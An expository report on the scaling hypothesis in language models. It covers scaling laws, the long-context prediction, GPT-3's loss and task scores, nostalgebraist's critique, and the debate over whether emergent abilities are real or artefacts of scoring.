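# The scaling hypothesis and long-context reasoning in language models

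## The scaling hypothesis and its prediction about long texts

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that enlarging a simple neural network of a suitable design, and training it on more data with more computing power, will give it abilities that smaller versions lack, without anyone designing those abilities one by one. The idea is old, but it gained ground after May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few written examples, which nobody had built it to do. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen (2020) took this as strong evidence for the hypothesis.

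The scaling hypothesis suggests that models will reason well over a whole book, or over the code of a large program, only once developers have networks that can take in that much text and have trained them at scale. We call this the long-context prediction. It combines several claims, some of which could be false even if the others are true.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Many tasks can be written as text for the model to continue. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Stanford HAI, gives the example of a model that translates by correctly finishing a sentence that begins "The Swahili translation of".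 Researchers call it in-context learning when a model does a task from instructions or examples in its input, with no change to the network.

The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into a prediction, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. They start at random values, and training adjusts them. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes training as a loop in which the model predicts the next item in a sample of text, a loss function scores the prediction, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters in response. The loop repeats until some stopping point. Developers then test the model on text they have held back, so that memorising the training data doesn't improve its score. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training,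 run over an enormous body of text.

The loss is the average error of the predictions. For a text of N tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2 the loss comes out in bits: a token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and a token to which it gave one eighth costs three. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

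Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Loss falls regularly as compute grows, and a formula fitted to such a relation is called a scaling law. Branwen uses L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048) for GPT-3, where L is the loss and C is compute in petaflop/s-days, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about a tenth. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the loss fell by about a quarter, from about 2.3 nats to 1.73. Branwen says it halved, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits.

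GPT-3 is a transformer, a network built around attention, the operation by which each token draws information from other tokens. In its original form, attention compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. This long kept the context window small, which is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. GPT-2 had a window of 1,024 tokens and GPT-3 had one of 2,048. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), windows later grew to around 100,000 tokens with GPT-4 Turbo and to a million or more in current models, which mix full attention with kinds that need less computation. By comparison, *The Ultra-Long Context Paradox* (Zhang, 2026) puts the average book at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens.

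*You Exist In The Long Context*, an essay for general readers, compares parameters to long-term memory and the window to short-term memory. The comparison is useful because a developer can increase the number of parameters and the size of the window independently. According to *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, models with windows of millions of tokens can take in far more text than they can reliably use. A model's effective context length is the length up to which it still does a given task well.

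### Strong and weak versions of the hypothesis

The strong scaling hypothesis, as Branwen states it, is that once someone has found a scalable architecture, such as attention, that applies in much the same way to any kind of input, developers can simply train larger and larger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". Branwen's reason is that such behaviour becomes the easiest way to do well on all the data. On this view, a powerful network is a scaled-up weak one, much as the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain.

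Branwen, writing as an outsider, attributed a weak scaling hypothesis to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In this account, DeepMind's researchers expected to replicate a mammalian brain module by module. Each module would be huge and expensive, and each could scale, but someone would still have to invent and tune it. Compute mattered because it helped researchers find the right algorithms. Two years later, Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* listed DeepMind among the organisations that were now giving priority to scaling, so the weak hypothesis is better treated as a general position than as the view of one company.

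The two versions imply different approaches to long texts. Someone who accepts the strong version will choose a general architecture with a wide context window, train it on a large amount of text and wait for reasoning over long inputs to appear. Under the weak version, that may never happen, because keeping track of a long text could require a specially designed mechanism, perhaps a separate memory or a search component.

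The labels are not standard. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use "weak" for the claim that loss falls with compute along a power law, and "strong" for the claim that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. Someone who holds Branwen's strong version will usually accept both claims. The rest of this report uses "strong" and "weak" in Branwen's senses.

### The long-context prediction

A language model with a 2,048-token window cannot connect a clue on page 3 of a novel with its explanation on page 300, however many parameters it has, because the two are never in the window together. The strong scaling hypothesis assumes an architecture suited to the task, which this model lacks. If a model with a suitable architecture is trained at scale, the hypothesis implies that it should develop the ability. This reasoning gives an expectation for each combination of model size and training.

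| | Trained on short texts only | Built for long inputs and trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| **Small model** | No long-text reasoning | No long-text reasoning (small-model claim) |
| **Large model** | No long-text reasoning (short-training claim) | Long-text reasoning appears (full-scale claim) |

The strong hypothesis supports the full-scale claim most directly. The small-model claim needs a further premise, that a small network cannot learn to reason over long text by other means, such as better data or longer training. The short-training claim is in slight tension with the hypothesis. Proponents of the hypothesis expect large networks to generalise beyond their training, so they could well expect a big enough model to learn to reason on short texts and then apply the skill to long ones. The short-training claim therefore needs the added premise that a network learns to handle distance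 only from examples where the relevant information is far apart.

Nobody seems to have published the whole prediction, but *The Scaling Hypothesis* comes close in two places. Branwen observes that the errors remaining late in training are hard to remove partly because the relevant pieces of text are "increasingly distant", as when a story describes someone as alive and, ten sentences later, as dead. Branwen also projects that a successor to GPT-3 with a thousand times the compute would reach a loss of 1.24. Branwen then asks what a drop to 1 or below would gain, "perhaps using wider context windows or recurrency" (recurrent networks carry a running memory from step to step), and answers "I don't know".

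Branwen is more hopeful about context windows in *Efficient Attention*, an annotated bibliography of ways to get transformers to handle sequences millions of tokens long. It suggests that such models could write coherent novels, which GPT-3 struggled to do, and notes that GPT-3 was far from perfect even within its 2,048-token window. Branwen thus identified two shortcomings, a short window and an imperfect grasp of the text within it, but did not say that long-text reasoning would appear only once both were fixed.

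Others at the time doubted that wider windows would help much. In *Current Limitations of Language Models*, Komatsuzaki (2020) pointed out that the average document in WebText, which OpenAI used to train GPT-2, was only about 1,000 tokens long. A wider window does little to improve predictions within the first thousand tokens of a text, whereas more parameters improve those too. Komatsuzaki concluded that models needed retrieval, a component that fetches relevant passages from the training data or from earlier in the same text. The argument is sound for average loss. But most web pages are short, so an ability that matters only in long texts would barely change the average, and the argument does not count against the long-context prediction.

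The closest thing to an explicit statement of the prediction is a recent essay by Zhang, who works on attention methods for million-token inputs. The essay describes "context grokking", in which gains in reasoning stay flat as developers lengthen the context from 4,000 tokens to 256,000, then appear suddenly past about 512,000, as if the ability had been "waiting for a scale threshold". It says the gains extend even to AIME, a mathematics competition with short problems. This claim is bolder than any in the table, and it differs from them because the threshold is in context length rather than model size. Zhang also cites no experiment for it. The long-context prediction is still best read as an inference from the scaling hypothesis that can't be attributed to anyone in particular.

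### What would count against each claim

A small model that reasons well over long inputs would refute the small-model claim. The test must use a model that can already solve the same kind of problem in a short text, since otherwise its failure on a long one can't be attributed to length. The task must also require the model to combine facts from different places, because finding and copying one sentence is much easier.

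The argument that small models will fail is that they lack capacity. *Six intuitions about large language models* offers a guess, which it calls hand-wavy, that small models have room only for simple correlations while large ones can learn complex heuristics. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports a more specific account by Shi and colleagues, in which extra context has predictive value but is hard to learn to use when data and model capacity are limited, so a longer context can even make a model worse. Because this account involves data as well as capacity, the claim that small models will fail would be false if enough long training text could make up for a lack of parameters.

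The short-training claim would be refuted if a large model trained only on short sequences could reason over a long one when given a wider window. In practice the evidence is harder to interpret, because developers commonly pretrain on short sequences and then continue pretraining on longer ones. If a very small amount of this longer training were enough, the claim would still be technically true, since some long training was necessary, but the model would have learned most of the skill from short text. It is more useful to ask how much long text a model needs and how that amount changes with its size.

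*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) can begin to answer this question. The study covers 109 training configurations at five model sizes, from 31 million to 821 million parameters, with a second training stage on sequences of 32,000 tokens. It then fits a scaling law to separate the effects of the number of parameters, short-text tokens and long-text tokens. Finding that long-text tokens made no difference with the other two inputs fixed would count against the short-training claim, while finding the same for parameters would count against the small-model claim. The study measures LongPPL, the prediction error on only those tokens that depend on distant text, which is not a direct measure of reasoning. It also cannot show what happens at full scale, because its largest model is less than a two-hundredth the size of GPT-3.

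The full-scale claim fails if large models, built for long inputs and trained on them, still cannot do with a long text what they can do with a short one. Models with million-token windows now exist, so researchers can test this. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* reports such a failure. Letting a model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers often improves results on hard problems, but in controlled tests on artificial long-text tasks the benefit shrank rapidly and then disappeared. The paper attributes this to "score dilution", which it describes as inherent to the standard form of attention. The newsletter Understanding AI likewise suggests that today's leading models will probably run into fundamental limits of attention fairly soon. If that is right, scaling up the same design will not help, and the weak hypothesis looks more plausible than the strong one.

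### "Not yet enough scale"

Defenders of the full-scale claim can dismiss any such result by saying the model was too small, and they can say the same when a model ten times larger fails. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the claim about emergent abilities is unfalsifiable in this way because it specifies neither which abilities will emerge nor at what scale. The claim that loss follows a power law is easier to falsify, because if the curve flattened, everyone would see it.

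With long texts, a defender of the strong hypothesis has a second excuse. The hypothesis applies only once someone has found a scalable architecture, so the defender can say that attention, or the current mix of full attention and variants that need less compute, was never the right one. The other two claims can also be defended against counterexamples. If a small model succeeds, a defender could say that it was not really small or that the task did not really require reasoning. If a model trained on short text succeeds, a defender could say that its training data may have included a few long documents.

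This problem has arisen in practice. In 2022 *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* forecast that the largest vision models would overcome adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a network, without further special research. In a 2025 note, Branwen called this "not yet proven" and added that the line of research had lapsed, partly because the field had turned to small models. The forecast named no model size, so it has neither come true nor failed. The same essay also made a testable forecast, that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models. ChatGPT showed that this was wrong, and Branwen marked it as the most important wrong prediction in the piece.

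If scores on a fixed task at a fixed length rise steadily as models grow, it is reasonable to expect further gains from a larger model. The case for more scale is much weaker if scores have stayed flat through several tenfold increases. This test doesn't work, however, if gains appear suddenly at a threshold. Zhang at least specifies the threshold, 512,000 tokens, but expects a long flat stretch before it, so flat results at shorter lengths are not evidence against the prediction. Cai (2026), in a post on X, warned that small-scale work on long context gives researchers "false signals" about what works. That may well be true, but it also makes it easy to dismiss any disappointing result from a laboratory without a large budget.

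Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their hypotheses and methods before running an experiment. For the long-context prediction, researchers could register a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, they could predict that a model with a trillion parameters, trained on sequences of a million tokens, will answer questions that combine five facts as accurately when the facts are scattered over 500,000 tokens as when they lie within 5,000.

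## Why better text prediction might bring new abilities

Scaling laws describe loss, so the scaling hypothesis, which is about abilities, needs a reason to think that a network that guesses the next token slightly better will also be better at arithmetic or logic. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives one, which Branwen calls the pretraining thesis. What people write depends on logic, cause and effect, and facts about the world. A network can predict much of this text without grasping these things, but not all of it, so a network that keeps improving must eventually grasp them.

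### From letter frequencies to reasoning

Branwen follows a single training run from start to finish, giving the loss in bits per character instead of bits per token. The figures are illustrative and based on experience with small recurrent networks that predicted text one character at a time.

An untrained network treats all 256 values of a byte as equally likely, so its loss is 8 bits per character. It first learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space appears about every five characters. That alone lowers the loss to about 5 bits, and it happens very fast because every character of the training text provides evidence. The network then learns words, punctuation and plurals, which lowers the loss to 3 or 4 bits. This stage is slower because any particular word is rare. After it, the network produces text that is spelled correctly but makes no sense.

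The network then learns which words tend to occur together. For example, it learns that "Washington" is more likely once "Jefferson" has appeared, and its loss drops below 3 bits. Learning word order and grammar lowers the loss to about 2 bits. The network can then use the "after" in "Jefferson was President after" to narrow down the name that follows. Its sentences start to make sense, although some are false. Each further tenth of a bit takes more training than the one before.

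Learning to predict the right pronoun barely lowers a network's loss, even though any reader would notice a wrong one at once. Branwen gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". If a network can't tell which pronoun fits, it gives "he" and "she" a probability of one half each, which adds one bit to its total loss on the sentence. Full mastery of pronouns would remove that bit. The sentence has 73 characters, so the saving is about 0.014 bits per character, in line with Branwen's figure of under 0.02.

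Other mistakes affect the average loss even less. Branwen estimates that when a story describes someone as alive and later as dead, the mistake adds less than 0.0001 bits per character. Similarly, if remembering a clue from an earlier chapter reduces a network's total loss by one bit in every 10,000 characters, its average loss falls by 0.0001 bits per character.

By this stage, the network can improve little by getting better at spelling and grammar. It still makes errors such as writing that ice cream put in a freezer will melt, or losing track of who is deceiving whom at a dinner party. Branwen argues that a network can remove such errors only by reasoning about the situation, and sums this up as "The last bits are deepest." The essay compares these last bits to the rare decisions in a person's life. Nearly everyone handles everyday actions well, and people differ mostly in unusual choices,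 a single one of which can put someone in prison.

A network could memorise examples instead of learning a general procedure, and Branwen thinks it does so at first. It can store tens of thousands of memorised sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up. But the internet contains far more sums than that. With enough examples, the general procedure becomes the more compact way to predict them all, and Branwen thinks the network may then switch to it quite abruptly. A small network, or one with little data, never makes this switch. Branwen presents this explanation of why scale should matter as a conjecture about what happens inside the network.

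The thesis also has a gap, which *The Scaling Hypothesis* acknowledges. It shows that a perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent, but not that building one is feasible. Reasoning might require more text than exists, or a network many orders of magnitude too large. A network might also keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Branwen had long found the thesis "an argument admitting neither confutation nor conviction", and changed position because GPT-3 worked. The case therefore depends on how fast loss falls with scale and what abilities a given fall in loss brings, both of which can be measured.

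### How fast loss falls

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made the standard early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, as long as neither of the other two was limiting the model. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. For example, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. The last column of the table is calculated from the fitted exponents.

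| What limits the model | Fitted loss, in nats | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | about a million times |

Two other findings bear on the scaling hypothesis. Kaplan and colleagues could vary the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss, as long as the number of parameters stayed the same. Believers in simple architectures would hope for this result. They also tested the models on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia. The loss there was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell along with the loss on the training text, so the models were not just learning the quirks of one collection of web pages.

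Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to increase parameters in proportion to C^0.73 and data in proportion to C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, developers would train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. Data can grow more slowly because loss falls faster with data than with parameters, so a smaller increase in data is enough to keep up with a growing model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this split looks odd at first, since the loss exponent for data is the larger of the two. OpenAI built GPT-3 along these lines and trained it on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

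The advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as much of each. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It outperformed their earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same compute. Branwen concluded in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the largest models of the day had been trained on too little text for their size, and predicted that parameter counts in models of the standard design would stop rising.

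Hoffmann and colleagues also used a different formula:

$$L(N, D) = L_{\infty} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The first term is a floor, the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor because text is partly random. The second is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains that training compute is approximately 6ND operations. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore looks for the N and D that minimize the sum. Kaplan and colleagues did not include a floor in their formulas, although they noted that the loss would have to flatten out before it reached zero.

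Researchers still use such laws, but with less confidence that any one of them holds everywhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, includes the floor in its definition of a scaling law and treats each law as a local empirical fit, since different training conditions give different slopes. Some later versions add more quantities. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* describes a 2023 version for models that see the same text more than once. It replaces the raw counts of tokens and parameters with "effective" ones, because surplus parameters learn features that the network already has. The 2026 study of continued pretraining on long texts also extends the law, using separate terms for short and long text. These formulas predict well close to the range of models used to fit them, but poorly far outside it.

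### The loss of GPT-3

GPT-3 gave the Kaplan laws their first big test. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude of compute and saw at most a slight departure from it. Branwen's formula, L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), comes from their results. For GPT-3's own compute, and then for a thousand times as much, it gives

$$2.57 \times 3640^{-0.048} \approx 1.73 \qquad\qquad 2.57 \times 3{,}640{,}000^{-0.048} \approx 1.24$$

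A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.72 wherever it starts, which is a fall of 28%.

Brown and colleagues do not give a unit for this cross-entropy loss, but it must be nats. Kaplan and colleagues define their loss in nats, and their compute law, published before GPT-3, gives 1.76 for a model with GPT-3's compute. If the 1.73 were in bits, it would be only 1.20 nats, far below the trend that GPT-3 supposedly followed.

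Branwen's claim that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss compares a figure in bits with one in nats. GPT-2's perplexity was about 10, which means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so GPT-2's loss was about 3.32 bits, or 2.30 nats. Measured in nats for both models, the loss fell from 2.30 to 1.73, or about a quarter, and evenSthis compares results on different test texts. OpenAI tested both models on the Penn Treebank, an older collection, where perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5. The loss therefore fell by 0.56 nats, almost the same amount as in the first comparison, but only 16% of the higher starting value.

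If anything, the correction helps Branwen's case. Branwen asks what a further 30% cut would bring, given how much GPT-3 had gained from a 50% cut. If the earlier cut was about 25%, the further cut would be slightly larger in percentage terms and nearly as large in nats.

The figure of 1.24 is less certain, because the formula has no minimum loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a minimum of 1.69 nats for their data. Their text and tokens differ from OpenAI's, so that number isn't directly comparable with GPT-3's 1.73. But if the minimum for OpenAI's data is anywhere near 1.69, a thousand times the compute would reduce the loss much less than Branwen projected.

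The essay's comparison with people also has a problem, because GPT-3 may already have predicted text as well as people do on average, or better. Branwen says that people predict English at about 0.7 bits per character, and asks how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted every string as well as they do. The human figure is uncertain. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had people guess upcoming letters in 1951 and estimated between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. GPT-3's loss was 1.73 nats, or 2.5 bits, per token. The web text that Kaplan and colleagues used averaged about 4.2 characters per token (96 gigabytes and 22.9 billion tokens). At that rate GPT-3's loss was about 0.6 bits per character.

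This conversion between different texts is rough, but GPT-3 clearly did not reason as well as people. A model can predict text better than people on average by knowing more names, dates and stock phrases, and still do worse where the next word depends on reasoning. Branwen's condition that the model must match people on *every* string is still sound, but average loss cannot show when a model has met it.

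### What GPT-3 could do at each size

Testing models of different sizes on the same tasks is a better way to find out what abilities come with lower loss. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens and with a 2,048-token window. They tested each task with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot), and with as many examples as fitted in the window, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). The table gives few-shot scores, in per cent, for five of the eight models. SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tests, and TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions that the models had to answer from memory.

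| Task | 125M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.0 | 32.1 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| SuperGLUE average | 50.2 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 66.9 | 73.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.5 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| Removing symbols inserted in a word | 0.1 | 4.2 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

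Loss fell smoothly with scale, but task scores followed different patterns. Trivia scores climbed steadily, as expected if larger networks hold more facts. Addition scores stayed near zero over most of the range and then rose to 100%. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real or result from how answers are scored. No model could restore reversed words, and the largest did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. A smooth loss curve is therefore little help in predicting which ability will come next.

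Arithmetic is the most interesting case, because Branwen says that a large enough network will stop memorising sums and learn to add. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 nevertheless answered 80% of the additions and 94% of the subtractions correctly, so it can't have been recalling memorised answers. Many of its mistakes were also ones that a person makes when working out a sum, such as failing to carry a 1.

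However, GPT-3's accuracy fell to about 25% with four-digit numbers and below 10% with five-digit numbers, which would not happen if it had fully learned the procedure. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models' accuracy in arithmetic closely tracks how often the numbers in the problem occur in large collections of text. Part of the problem is that the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, cuts long numbers in unpredictable places. Branwen notes that writing the numbers with commas noticeably improved GPT-3's five-digit addition. Most plausibly, GPT-3 had learned something between a table of sums and a method for adding, which worked best on familiar numbers.

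### Smarter, or only more reliable?

The blogger nostalgebraist accepted most of the argument and rejected its last step. Writing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, the author reconstructs it as follows:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, and they need no new ideas to achieve this.
2. It could fall all the way to the floor that the randomness of text imposes.
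3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities. To predict a textbook of advanced mathematics perfectly, for example, it would have to be able to write one.
4. Models become more capable quickly enough for realistic increases in scale to matter.

nost agrees with the first three steps. The fourth is about speed. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute, the scaling curves are important, but if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times, they are irrelevant. Perhaps the abilities that people care about lie in the very last sliver of loss, too thin to measure. Branwen's pronoun arithmetic points the same way: if mastering pronouns saves so little, mastering something rarer and harder could save almost nothing, and training might take forever to get there.

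Enthusiasts' main evidence for the fourth step was that GPT-3 seemed much smarter than GPT-2, but nost thought this evidence was poor because it came from prompting. A prompt tests both whether a model can infer the task and whether it can perform it, so a capable model that misinterprets the prompt gets a low score. Larger models are better at inferring the task, so their rising scores can exaggerate how much better they have become at performing it.

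For example, nost cites another blogger, janus, who experimented with translation from French. When GPT-3 did badly without examples, it often hadn't translated at all, but had repeated the French sentence or printed a blank line. When it did translate, the results seemed about as good as they were with examples. A hundred pairs of sentences can't teach anyone French, so the examples must have served mainly to show that the task was translation. In a footnote to their paper, Brown and colleagues had already left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

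Instead, nost recommends "ecological evaluation", by analogy with putting food at the end of a maze. Researchers train the model, or a small component attached to it, on the task itself, so that success is clearly defined. BERT-Large, a transformer about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, scored 69.0 on SuperGLUE when trained this way, while GPT-3 scored 71.8 with prompts. In nost's view, either prompting had hidden most of what GPT-3 could do or the extra size had added very little, and prompting alone could not show which. The comparison is not quite fair to GPT-3, which saw 32 examples per task, while BERT-Large trained on 125,000. It does show that a much smaller model can come within three points of GPT-3's score when trained on the task.

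nost also had a positive view of what scale does, formed by reading tens of thousands of samples from models of different sizes. Larger models, on this view, mostly do more reliably what small ones already do some of the time. Training reduces the worst errors first, so a model becomes passable at almost everything while it is still small, and then improves a little everywhere. OpenAI researchers had reported, for instance, that only models with around 3 billion parameters understood the order of the US presidents. When nost gave much smaller GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates, the right name was often among their ten best guesses even when it wasn't the first.

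According to nost, the mistakes themselves do not improve. In one GPT-3 sample, a plot summary of a Harry Potter film, the headmaster Dumbledore is killed and then appears alive in the hospital wing, and the summary ends as a cheerful film review. Branwen expected scale to remove this same error, in which a dead character is alive again. nost predicted that larger models would write for longer before making it, but that the result would be just as senseless.

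Parts of the post were already out of date when it appeared. nost wrote it in July 2021 and published it unfinished that November, with a warning that the author no longer fully endorsed all of it and notes on two errors. First, the post had said that nobody knew how GPT models would do in a fairer test. A March 2021 paper had used P-tuning, which finds a good prompt by training instead of by hand, to bring GPT models level with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE, though nost knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3. Second, the post had said that abilities almost never appear suddenly, and had allowed only GPT-3's arithmetic as an exception. Early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of difficult tasks, included two tasks on which scores jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

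Larger models have since produced results that count heavily against nost's forecast that they would be "highly impactful, but banal". The forecast was that they would get better at producing text that *sounds* like abstract reasoning, and that "little will come of it". In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, which skill at guessing what a prompt means could not account for.

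The implication for the fourth step is less clear. Branwen's thesis is about pretraining. Because developers now also train their models after pretraining, partly by rewarding correct solutions to problems, and let them write out long chains of reasoning before answering, the proof can't be attributed to lower loss alone.

nost may even have been right about what scale does. Suppose that a proof takes 100 steps and that one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one proof in 38,000, while a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish nine out of ten. The second model is only more reliable than the first, but it can prove theorems and the first, for practical purposes, cannot.

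## Whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to

The arithmetic of the 100-step proof also underlies a long dispute about scaling. On many tasks, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, and then their scores climb steeply. The larger models may have gained an ability that the smaller ones lacked, or the ability may have grown steadily while the test gave no credit for it until it was nearly complete.

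### Abilities that smaller models lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that such an ability cannot be predicted by extending the trend in smaller models' scores. Scores stay near chance up to some threshold of scale, then rise well above chance.

They looked for such curves in published results for five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. For each task they plotted every model's score against its training compute. For four of the tasks, the table lists a model that rose above chance and the scale at which it did so.

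| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions picked to trip up GPT-3 models | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, judging whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

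Of these cases, Word in Context best supports the strong scaling hypothesis. GPT-3 failed the test at every size. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was the network's design, in which each token can draw only on the text before it, and proposed a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM kept the one-directional design and still scored near chance with 62 billion parameters, but increasing it to 540 billion was enough to bring its score clearly above chance.

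Wei and colleagues point out that the thresholds aren't fixed. On MMLU, Gopher rose above chance at 280 billion parameters, but Chinchilla did so at 70 billion, with similar compute and more text. Training on written instructions at first seemed to help only models of about 100 billion parameters and to harm those of 8 billion or fewer, but another group later got it to work in smaller models of a different type. The evidence that small models lack an ability therefore applies to models as they were trained at the time, and doesn't show that a small model could never acquire it.

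### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument starts from the scaling laws. Suppose that the loss per token of the answer, ℓ, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. The probability p that the model gives to the right token then rises smoothly too. Now suppose that the answer is k tokens long and that the model gets a point only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

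$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^{k} = e^{-k\,\ell(N)}$$

The table shows this calculation for a five-token answer. Its last column gives the average number of wrong tokens. This is roughly the token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Wrong tokens, on average |
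|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of errors falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 59%. A small test makes this improvement look more sudden. A model in the first row of the table gets about one answer in 400 right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions and seem to have no ability at all. Gaps between model sizes also make the improvement look more sudden, because the steep part of the curve can fall between two models.

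Multiple-choice tests can hide gradual improvement for a different reason. The model gets a point only if it gives the right option more probability than any other, so a gradual rise in that probability doesn't affect the score until the right option becomes the most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats this as the general case, in which some underlying score grows with the logarithm of scale and the benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold. This produces a jump on a single question, but the average over a whole benchmark will jump only if a large share of the questions cross their thresholds at about the same scale, and the argument doesn't explain why they would.

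Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the assumption that errors are independent is false. In an addition problem, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. When errors cluster like this, more answers are entirely right than the formula predicts, and the curve bends less sharply.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first used arithmetic to test whether abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how answers are scored. It tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scores on problems with four- or five-digit answers rose sharply with model size when only fully correct answers counted, but improved steadily when the same answers were scored by edit distance. With many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically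 as answers got longer, as expected when every token must be correct.

Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench. If abilities arrive suddenly, the jumps should show up under any sensible metric, but at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics produced any. More than 92% of the jumps that Wei had listed by hand came from two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice score. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of all the curves used those two metrics. In a more direct test, they took tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped under the multiple-choice score, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

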